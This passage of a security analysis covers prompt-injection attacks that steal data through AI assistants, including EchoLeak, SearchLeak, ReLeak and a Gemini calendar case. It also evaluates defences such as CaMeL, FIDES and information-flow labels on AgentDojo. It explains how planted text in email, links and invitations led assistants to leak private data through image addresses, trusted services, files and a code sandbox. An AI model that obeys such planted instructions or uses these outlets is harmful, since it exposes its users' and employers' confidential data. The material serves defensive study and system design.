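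Aim reported the fault to Microsoft in January 2025. It published the details only after Microsoft had addressed the fault, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made the first repairs in April and the full fix, on its own servers, in May. The public advisory and Aim's account followed on 11 June.

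Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said that customers did not need to act and that there was no evidence of exploitation. Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The first claim is easier to support, because an investigator can fail to find traces of an attack that did happen. But Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service through which the data would have passed, so it was better placed than any customer to find such traces.

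Ravia and Willison also disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia describes it as the first practical attack on a language model application that criminals could have used. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post with the same title as Ravia's account, Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, too, planted instructions led a model to put private data into the address of a link. The two descriptions can both be right, because the basic method was familiar but the route through a widely used workplace product, without the user clicking anything, was new.

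### Making an answer safe after the browser has started to display it

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) described another way to get data out of Copilot. It is an attack chain in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, calendars and files. Microsoft logged it as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical.

The outside text arrived through a pre-filled link, as in Reprompt, rather than an email. Varonis was surprised that this also worked in a business product with additional safeguards. The victim had to click the link once. Because the link led to a Microsoft address, tools that block suspicious links would be unlikely to stop it.

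Copilot then searched the victim's mail and produced an answer containing an image with private data in its address. To stop browsers from loading such images, Microsoft's software wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser show markup as plain text. But Copilot streams its answers, sending each part to the browser as the model writes it, and the software added the code block only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image.

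Suppose an answer takes eight seconds to write and the model finishes the image address after two. The browser requests the image at 2.1 seconds, and the sanitiser (the program that makes the answer safe) runs at 8 seconds. The sanitiser may correctly recognise every dangerous image and still be 5.9 seconds too late. For each piece of text x, the orchestrator has to ensure that

time when sanitising of x ends ≤ time when the browser receives x

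An output classifier has the same problem if it labels only the finished answer. The user may have read most of the text before the classifier returns "not allowed" and the chat window can delete the answer.

The simplest solution is to hold the whole answer until the checks finish. In the example, the employee would see an empty window for at least eight seconds. An integrator could instead check and release the answer in pieces, but a piece can end halfway through a link. The form of Markdown link used in EchoLeak is especially hard to check this way because its address may come several paragraphs after the clickable words. The filter would have to hold those words back or show them as plain text until the address arrived.

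A third approach is to stream the answer as plain text and turn on links and images only after the last check. The employee can start reading immediately and loses only some formatting for a few seconds. Streaming plain text prevents automatic requests, but it does not help when the words themselves are harmful or confidential. Varonis advises integrators to treat streamed output as untrusted and to sanitise it when the browser renders it, not in a later step.

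The image in SearchLeak also had to get past Copilot's image policy, which allowed images only from listed servers. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the list and had a feature that fetched a picture from a given address to search for similar ones. The browser contacted only Bing, and Bing's server sent the private data to the attacker's server as part of the address it requested. Varonis demonstrated the attack chain with an email's subject line, which is short but may contain a login code.

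Clubic's *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d’exfiltration* dates Microsoft's fix to early June, before publication, and notes that Varonis reported no active exploitation. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, users did not have to do anything to receive the fix.

### What a list of trusted domains can guarantee

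Teams and Bing played the same part in these two attacks. If L is the list of permitted servers and host(u) is the server in an image address u, the browser enforces this rule:

request u only if host(u) ∈ L

The integrator wants a stronger guarantee, that the data in u reaches no server outside L. Let F(h) be the set of servers to which server h will forward data at the request of whoever wrote the address. The browser's rule provides the stronger guarantee only if

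F(h) ⊆ L for every h ∈ L

If a service fetches any address it receives, F(h) includes every server on the public internet. An attacker who knows that the list includes such a service can use it to bypass the list.

Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May of that year, and Varonis used Bing in much the same way about a year later. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked the list for other services that fetched outside addresses, as Varonis now recommends to integrators. Such a check isn't easy for a company of Microsoft's size, because the developers of an image search feature may not know that another team's security policy depends on how the feature behaves. A new feature can also make a domain unsafe without any change to the list.

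Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and permitting only the first-party sources an application needs, without entries that cover all subdomains. This would shorten the list of permitted sources, but it would not necessarily have stopped either attack, since Teams and Bing are both first-party services for Microsoft. A more precise list would help more, because a Content Security Policy can permit a single folder on a server, such as one that holds only icons, and so exclude a preview service elsewhere on the same server.

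They also propose a signed media proxy. The application sends all image requests through its own server, which fetches an address only if it has a valid signature and has not expired. The dialogue model cannot produce signatures, so an address that it composes from private data fails the check. This works only if the application signs just the addresses that it has chosen itself, such as those of pictures in the company's files. If it signs every address in the model's answer, addresses composed from private data will pass the check too.

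Checks on the answer's content are less reliable. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging unusually long responses and strings that look like encoded data. This might catch an attempt to send out a whole contract, but it could miss a six-digit login code, which adds only six characters to an address, or the title of an email, which looks like normal text. They also suggest scanning answers for credentials and personal data, which would catch some of these cases but would miss, for example, the price the company is willing to pay Norden.

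Reddy and Gujral's case study includes a table of which measures should stop which steps of the attack. They expect a strict image policy and a signed proxy to block the automatic request, but do not expect marking outside text in the prompt to block it. These expectations are reasonable, but they come from analysis alone, since Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments.

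An integrator could also stop the chat window from displaying any image whose address comes from the model's text. The orchestrator could still attach a picture from a document it had retrieved, using its own record of where the picture is. The assistant could no longer show product photographs from the web, for example, but the company would no longer need to know how every trusted server handles an image address. Links would still need separate treatment because employees can click them.

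### Files and programs as further outlets

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The research came from Cato AI Labs, whose team had found EchoLeak at Aim Security before Cato Networks bought that company in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test hostile prompts.

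All three attacks began with an email that Copilot processed as part of a normal request, and Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not follow openly hostile commands but could still treat planted instructions as legitimate requests. The researchers had used essentially the same weakness in 2025.

The first outlet was an image address that Bing fetched, as in SearchLeak. The researchers reported their findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so they had found another working outlet through Bing within about 11 weeks of the SearchLeak fix.

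The second outlet was a file that Copilot created and saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's background software then opened the link, even if the conversation had already ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A browser's image policy could not have prevented the request, because no browser made it. A filter that checked only the chat text shown on screen would also have missed the link.

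This case shows why an integrator needs to track what happens to a file after the assistant saves it. The company may have virus scanners, search indexes and preview services that process new documents, and some of them may open links. They may also treat a file created from an employee's account as the employee's own work. Blocking the background software's access to outside servers, or preventing it from opening links in files created by the assistant, would have closed this outlet, but some features that depend on outside content, such as previews of linked pages, would stop working.

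The third outlet was Copilot's code interpreter, the sandbox where it runs Python programs, for example to calculate totals in a spreadsheet. The researchers got a program in the sandbox to send confidential data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

Unlike the other two faults, the sandbox fault was inside the component, because the sandbox did not meet its written guarantee. Nobody had promised that Bing would never fetch an outside address, and fetching one is part of searching by image. A sandbox that met its specification would have stopped the attack. An integrator who relied on that specification could reasonably have given the sandbox confidential data, and might have seen no need to check what its programs tried to send.

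The integrator can test such a guarantee by running a harmless program that tries to contact a server the company controls. One failed attempt proves little, though, because a sandbox may block ordinary web requests and still let data out by another route. The integrator can limit the damage if the guarantee is wrong by keeping confidential files out of the sandbox unless the task requires them.

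Microsoft patched the sandbox fault (CVE-2026-78501) on 17 September, the file fault (CVE-2026-124132) on 11 November and the image fault (CVE-2026-124115) on 15 November. The image fault therefore remained open for 87 to 109 days after the researchers reported it, depending on the exact report date. Infosecurity Magazine notes that at the time of publication, only the sandbox fault had a full public record, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. The identifiers for the other two were reserved but had no details, so outsiders had to rely mainly on Cato's account.

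The three routes could work independently, so closing any one of them was less likely to stop the attack. The researchers also considered an attacker combining the routes, but did not demonstrate all three running together.

### A calendar event that an outsider can read

In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Miggo had found a way to attack Google's assistant Gemini through Google Calendar. An outsider could plant instructions in a calendar invitation. When the invited person later asked Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule, Gemini read the invitation and followed the instructions. The attack needed no request to an outside server.

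Gemini summarised the user's private meetings for a particular day, put the summary in the description of a new calendar event, and then gave the user a harmless answer. In many company configurations, the attacker could see the event and read the summary. Google has since fixed the fault.

The system did not check who could read the new event. A private meeting might be visible to two people, but the new event was visible to everyone with access to that calendar, including the attacker. A list of trusted domains would not have helped, because the data stayed within Google Calendar. Checking the user's permissions would not have helped either, because she was allowed to read her meetings and create events.

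Suppose the staff assistant can update a list of suppliers that Norden's sales office can also read. The orchestrator might treat an update as an internal action and allow it without further checks. But if the assistant copies the company's maximum price into a comment field, the sales office can read it. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on who can read the result, as well as on whether the company owns the software that stores it.

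The same report quotes Praetorian, another security company, which had extracted an assistant's standing instructions by getting it to encode them and write them into a form field. Praetorian warned that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may leak data, even if the chat window is tightly restricted. This risk applies only to places an attacker can read, directly or through someone else. An integrator reviewing an assistant's actions can start by listing every place it can write to and who has access to each.

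### Repaired outlets and the ways in that remained

| Case | How outside text entered | How the data left | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address, which Teams fetched | May 2025 |
| Gemini calendar case | Calendar invitation | Description of a new event | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link with a query already filled in | Image address, which Bing fetched | Early June 2026 |
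| ReLeak: code | Email | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak: files | Email | Link in a file, which background software opened | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: images | Email | Image address, which Bing fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft closed particular outlets, but outside text could still influence Copilot. Hostile email worked in both EchoLeak and ReLeak, and a pre-filled link worked in both Reprompt and SearchLeak. Builders have no complete way to stop models from following planted text, so when one outlet is closed, an attacker can look for another. New Copilot features, such as the ability to write files or run code, can create more outlets.

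According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began stripping reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts. An option to exclude outside email altogether would block this entry route, but employees need answers from that mail, so companies have a practical reason to leave the option off.

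An assistant can also help an attacker find the remaining gaps. TechRadar reports that in the CoSnitch research, Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot why it refused certain requests, and its explanations helped the researchers map its safeguards and work around them. A short refusal would have revealed less, but it would also have been less useful to an honest employee trying to find out what went wrong.

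The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The repeated failure of the injection classifier is a strong example, but the series cannot show whether Copilot became easier or harder to attack overall, because researchers publish the attack chains that work and seldom report how many attempts failed. AI agents could also find more faults even in a product that had improved. Cato and Varonis both sell security products, but Microsoft's fixes support their claims that the faults were real.

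Microsoft and Google fixed every fault in the table before the researchers published the details, and customers did not have to install anything to get the fixes for EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The published accounts of the Microsoft cases report no known victims. The attacks described are demonstrations by researchers, so they do not measure how many thefts have occurred.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety when an attack leaves few visible traces. EchoLeak kept the hostile email out of Copilot's references, and the outgoing requests in the image attacks went through Microsoft's own services. A company that checked its network records would have seen an employee's browser contacting Teams or Bing, as it routinely does. Microsoft could see more, but its customers depend on what it chooses to investigate and report. An integrator that runs its own assistant can keep better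 evidence by recording which passages were in each prompt, which requests and files the answer led to, and where its services forwarded those requests.

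## Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Some designers accept that the dialogue model will sometimes follow planted text, and use ordinary software between components to limit the consequences. The software applies rules to facts the orchestrator can record, such as who sent an email and who would receive a message, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

### Any two of three

The simplest rule, which Willison (2025) sets out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is that one assistant should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data by planting text needs all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that combined them by itself because it could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. He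 distrusts guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

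An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions, such as deleting a file, that do damage without sending anything out.

The staff assistant has all three properties, so the company would have to give one up.

| What the company removes | What the assistant can still do | What employees lose |
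|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Answer from internal documents and colleagues' mail, and send messages | Answers from Norden's mail, other outside mail and web pages |
| Private data | Search the web and fill in forms | Answers about the company's own mail, contracts and prices |
| Ways to send or change anything | Answer from all the mail and documents the employee may read | Sending mail, creating events, saving files, web searches, and images or links in answers |

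The last choice best fits the question about the Norden renewal, since answering it requires no action. But the company has to find and close every outlet, including the image requests that EchoLeak used. The first choice is harder to enforce than it looks, because a colleague's email may quote Norden's. Filtering by sender would let the quotation through, so the orchestrator would need to know who wrote each part of an email.

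Meta also allows partial restrictions. An email assistant might send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, the staff assistant could research Norden on the web, then lose its outside connections for the rest of the session before opening the purchasing file.

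Long-term memory complicates a rule that applies to sessions. If a memory came from a web page, as in the CoSnitch attack, an orchestrator would have to treat it as untrusted content every time it was retrieved.

The rule is also coarse, because one email from outside makes the whole session untrusted, even if the employee's next request is unrelated to it.

### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control applies the same idea to individual pieces of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for AI agents developed at Microsoft. Each value carries a label with two parts. One part records whether the value is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. A value made from x and y inherits the stricter label:

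trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before the agent acts, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A message may go out only if

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Suppose the purchasing employee asks the staff assistant to compare Norden's latest offer with the company's price limit and send the result to her manager. Norden has copied the manager on its email.

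| Step | Value | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | Yes | Anyone |
| 2 | The price limit, from the purchasing file | Yes | Employee, manager |
| 3 | Norden's mail | No | Employee, manager, Norden |
| 4 | The comparison, made from steps 2 and 3 | No | Employee, manager |
| 5 | The decision to send and the manager's address, taken from step 1 | Yes | Anyone |

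The orchestrator can send the message because the request supplied both the decision and the address, and the manager is permitted to read the comparison. If planted text in the mail replaced the address with Norden's, the message would fail both checks, because the new address would come from an untrusted source and Norden is not permitted to read the comparison.

This works only if the model that decides to send the message has not read Norden's mail. In an ordinary assistant, the dialogue model has read it, so the software has to label everything the model writes afterwards "untrusted", including the request to message the manager. The policy would then block a harmless task. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's prompt.

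### A planner that does not read the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as the price in an email. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the extracted values under names such as "offer", without ever showing the values to the planning model.

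Norden can therefore influence the value called "offer", but cannot add a step to the program. If the program already has separate instructions for high and low offers, Norden's figure can determine which one runs.

Even when the models are separated, planted text can change the values passed to a tool. For example, a program might correctly send a report to "the address in the mail", but planted text could change that address. CaMeL therefore also records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks policies each time the program calls a tool.

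FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, gives the planning model more freedom. It hides a value from the planner only when showing it would make the prompt's label stricter. The planner can read a hidden value, but its later actions are then more tightly limited. It can also ask the isolated model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as "yes" or "no" for whether Norden's mail requests a meeting.

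A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a new instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let such an answer guide an action, because it is unlikely to carry an injection. Whether this is safe depends on the question. If the planner asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays when the answer is "yes", an attacker who controls that one bit can trigger the payment.

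### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and about 35 attacker's goals, which it plants in the data that an agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. The successful attacks in the table exclude cases that they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, and the task rates come from runs without attacks.

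| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text from the planner prevented most attacks, but the label checks were needed to stop the rest. Without these checks, the planner could open a hidden value and follow an instruction inside it.

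Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner, which had the same label checks. With the four environments weighted equally, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. That 34-point drop matters more than the 8% gain to a company replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES.

Much of that loss came from tasks in which the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. These made up over 40% of tasks in banking and Slack, compared with 5% in the workspace. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids if the file is untrusted. A staff assistant would have the same difficulty following a supplier's manual. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from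 41%.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". The quoted phrase seems generous, because Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that designs of this type reduce completed tasks by up to 30% on the same benchmark.

### When one protected agent instructs another

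*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CaMeL's protection survives when several agents work together. One agent read a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately, with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. When the database contained a planted instruction, the system also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

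The first two agents in the chain kept to their original programs. The coordinating agent then included the database summary in a message to the notification agent, which treated the message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction in the message and added the extra email.

This is a junction fault. The notification agent treated all the text in its instructions as trusted, but the coordinating agent had never guaranteed that it was. As with McCullough's secure systems, protecting each part separately did not make the combined system secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then some request will let that data shape another agent's plan.

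The multi-CaMeL defense gives every message between agents two channels, one for the instruction and one for values from tools, with their labels attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For the test, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
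|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got through the agents' separate protection did so by passing from one agent's data into another's instructions. These tests used no policies on who could read or receive data, so the zeros show that attacks could not add steps to a plan, but the tests did not measure how well CaMeL prevents leaks through permitted steps.

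GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so the design did not improve its security there. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as general robustness, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. For the strongest models, the main reason to use CaMeL is now its protection against attacks that no benchmark yet includes.

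Stronger models also lose less performance with CaMeL. On another benchmark of 112 industrial tasks for groups of agents, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively.

### What the proofs leave out

Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under the stated assumptions, an agent cannot directly copy secret data anywhere an outsider may read it. The proof does not cover what the outsider learns from the agent's choice of actions.

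Suppose the employee tells the assistant to accept Norden's meeting invitation only if the offer is below the company's price limit. The acceptance contains no secret, but Norden can infer from it that the offer is below the limit. If Norden knows that the limit lies in a range of 10,000 and can test ten different offers, it can narrow the range to about ten. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public once it had read something secret.

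The guarantee also depends on correct labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels were therefore based on where attacks would appear, which an integrator doesn't know in advance. Some labels are also hard to choose. The signed Norden contract, for example, is an internal record, but Norden's lawyers may have written half of it. An email's sender and recipients are a reasonable first estimate of its readers, though someone may have shared it more widely.

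CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user's request is trustworthy. Reprompt and RovoBlast broke that assumption with links that put the attacker's request in the chat window. A planner would write a program for that request just as it would for the employee's. A strict rule about recipients could still stop the data from leaving, but Kolluri and colleagues allow a message if its recipients may read its contents or if a trusted request led to it. That policy would treat the request from the link as trusted and allow the price limit to be sent to an outsider. Their design, like FIDES, treats attacks through the user's request as out of scope.

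Policies protect only the actions they cover. Costa and colleagues treat a response to the user as harmless by default and check labels just before tool calls. That default would miss an image request like EchoLeak's. Their framework can also check responses, but only if the integrator defines displaying an answer as an action with its own policy.

A planted falsehood, such as a wrong renewal date in Norden's mail, can pass every check, because the employee is allowed to read the mail and nothing has left the company. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the isolated model return an empty summary. Their count of successful injections also excludes attacks that only changed text.

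A policy could require every value in an answer to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could no longer summarise outside mail. It might be more useful to show the label beside the answer, so that the employee knows the date came from Norden. The label should also stay with the text if she saves it.

### Fewer interruptions and earlier checks

When a policy blocks an action, the orchestrator can ask the employee to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label checks by comparing agents that used them with agents that acted without permission. Many products already ask for approval before acting. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, can read files in a common programming editor without approval but needs it for other actions. Labels can reduce the number of approval requests because the agent has to ask only when an action fails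 a check.

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives its planner the labels and policies in advance, and the planner searches for a plan that complies with them. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals requested in completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
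| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The approval counts exclude failed tasks, in which agents often kept attempting forbidden actions.

PRUDENTIA avoids some approval requests by asking the employee to vouch for a document instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, she can answer once instead of ten times, but her approval also covers any instruction she overlooked. The researchers assumed that people would reject malicious actions and did not test whether they would. They acknowledge that people who see frequent requests begin to approve them without thinking, so fewer requests may make each one more effective.

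CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and tests rules about their order, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". CaMeL might detect a missing approval only after a long, resource-intensive analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and gives the planning model an example of what could go wrong, so that the model can write a better plan. Because it simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes this kind of checking difficult and recommends a purpose-built language.

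These designs also give integrators more work and make users wait longer. CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool returns output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. FIDES makes extra calls to its isolated model, which take more time and tokens, though Costa and colleagues had not optimised it for speed.

Integrators can now get at least one of these systems from a vendor. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. The release shows that a vendor considers the method ready for others to build on, but not how many companies use it or how often its labels are right in real mailboxes.

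## Reviewing the design of a composed system

Before choosing among these defences, an integrator needs to know where outside text enters its system and what effects it can have. Reviewers can learn this from diagrams, settings and code before anyone runs an attack.

*Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that thoroughly tests a support chatbot's typed input and answers but leaves retrieved text out of the test plan. As a result, every test passes, but an instruction planted in a document still gets through.

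Suppose the company reviews its staff assistant after repairing some better-known faults. The retriever now searches only documents the employee may read. A classifier checks retrieved passages as well as typed messages, and the chat window displays no images or clickable links from the model's answers. The assistant can send mail and save files, but it needs the employee's approval before it writes to an address outside the company. The review has five steps:

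1. List the losses the company will not accept.
2. Draw every flow of data and mark the trust boundaries.
3. Write an interface contract for each junction.
4. Trace each untrusted source to each place where the system can act or send data.
5. Repair the faults, and repeat the review when a junction changes.

The company lists three possible losses: Norden learns the most the company would pay for the renewal, an employee reads a file she isn't authorized to open, or the contract renews because nobody noticed the deadline.

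### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows where data comes from, which programs process it and where it ends up. In the diagram below, the rows are numbered and the vertical lines are trust boundaries.

```
     OUTSIDE           |  STAFF AND FILES         |  ASSISTANT'S SERVERS
                       |                          |
 1   mail senders -----|-> mailbox, documents ----|-> retriever --> orchestrator
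 2   web links --------|-> chat window -----------|-> input classifier --> orchestrator
 3                     |                          |   orchestrator <--> dialogue model
 4                     |                          |   orchestrator <--> memory
 5                     |                          |   orchestrator <--> answer cache
 6   web servers <-----|-- browser, previews <----|-- output classifier <-- orchestrator
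 7   recipients <------|-- sent mail, files <-----|-- action tools <-- orchestrator
 8                     |   support staff <--------|-- logs <-- orchestrator
 9                     |   chat window <----------|-- error handler <-- all components
```

Rows 4, 5, 8 and 9 and the link previews in row 6 are easy to leave out, because an assistant can answer a question without them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from logs, memories and retrieval stores need different remedies, so a single box marked "data" would hide the differences. Reviewers can look for missing flows by listing every place the software writes to and checking what each component does when it fails. OWASP's *General controls* lists assets to check the diagram against, including documents and system prompts that software inserts into the model's input automatically.

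A third boundary, which the diagram does not show, runs between employees. It matters wherever they share a log or a cache.

### A contract for each junction

The last column gives what happens when the check fails or the receiver's assumption proves false.

| Junction | Content | Possible authors | Receiver's assumption | What enforces it | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document stores to retriever | Mail and files | Colleagues, and anyone who can email the employee | The employee may read each item | Permission filter inside the search | The search returns nothing |
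| Chat window to orchestrator | A message | The employee, or the author of a link that fills the box | The employee chose to send it | Nothing | An outsider's request carries the employee's name |
| Retriever to dialogue model | Five passages | Colleagues and outside senders | The passages contain no instructions to follow | Classifier, tags and the model's training | The model may follow planted text |
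| Memory to dialogue model | Stored facts | Anyone whose text was once in a prompt | The employee wanted to keep them | Nothing | Planted text returns in later sessions |
| Cache to chat window | An earlier answer | The authors of its sources | The reader may see those sources | A separate cache for each employee and a permission check | The assistant writes a new answer |
| Dialogue model to chat window | An answer | The model, influenced by the whole prompt | The answer is safe to display | Output classifier, and the rule against images and links | The window withholds the answer |
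| Error handler to chat window | An error message | The company's software, or whoever wrote text that it quotes | The message is technical and harmless | Nothing | The window displays it with images and links |
| Dialogue model to mail tool | Recipients and text | The model, influenced by the whole prompt | Company addresses reach only staff | A check of each address's domain | The mail leaves without approval |
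| Dialogue model to file store | A document | The model, influenced by the whole prompt | Links do nothing until someone clicks | Nothing | A preview service opens the link |
| Orchestrator to logs | Full prompts, answers and errors | Everyone above | Anyone who can open the log may read its contents | A login for support staff | Support staff read restricted text |

Four rows have "Nothing" in the enforcement column. The problems in the mail and log rows are harder to spot, because each has a working control that enforces something different from what the receiver assumes.

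### Faults the table reveals

**A group address with an outside member.** The company once created a mail group for arranging the renewal meetings, and Norden's account manager belongs to it. The employee asks the assistant to send her price comparison to this group. Because the group's address is on the company's own domain, the mail tool sends the message without asking for approval, and Norden receives the price limit. The directory correctly lists the address as internal, and the tool follows its specification. To fix the fault, the orchestrator has to replace the group with its members before it checks the recipients.

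**An error message that bypasses the output checks.** Planted text makes the model choose a file name that contains an image address. The file store correctly rejects the name but quotes it in an error message. The rule against images covers only the model's answers, so the chat window displays the image and the browser requests it. A reviewer who saw only the file store would probably consider the detailed error message helpful. The company can fix this by displaying all error messages as plain text or replacing them with fixed wording and a reference number.

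The orchestrator logs full prompts, including retrieved passages, so that the company can investigate attacks, but the log ignores document permissions. When a director asks about replacing Norden, the board paper goes into the log, where support staff can read it. Recording only the identity and version of each passage would prevent this, and investigators could open the documents with their own permissions. But they would lose the evidence if someone deleted a hostile email, so the company might also keep copies of outside emails and let only a few people open them.

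Similarly, if the employee moves to marketing, the retriever stops returning supplier contracts, but the price limit may remain in her assistant's memory. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting stored memory that the system no longer needs. The company would have to link that deletion to its personnel records so that a job change triggers it.

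Checking each component against its own specification would miss all four faults. Bahmad's scheme would catch some related faults because it checks the input, processing and output, and its processing checks cover cache keys and session identifiers. It does not mention logs or error messages.

### From each source to each exit

The reviewers next trace outside text through the diagram. They assume that any text in the prompt can influence anything the model writes, which is also the assumption behind label checks.

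| Exit | Norden's mail | Pre-filled link | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Mail to an outside address | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Mail to an internal group | Classifier only | Classifier only | Open |
| Image in an error message | Classifier only | Classifier only | Open |
| Link in a saved file | Classifier only | Classifier only | Open |
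| Entry in a log | Classifier only | Classifier only | Open |

"Classifier only" means the text must pass the input classifier, but no fixed rule guards the exit. Memory entries skip that classifier because the orchestrator adds them directly to the prompt. Of the 18 combinations, a fixed rule blocks three, the employee's approval guards three, a classifier guards eight, and four are open.

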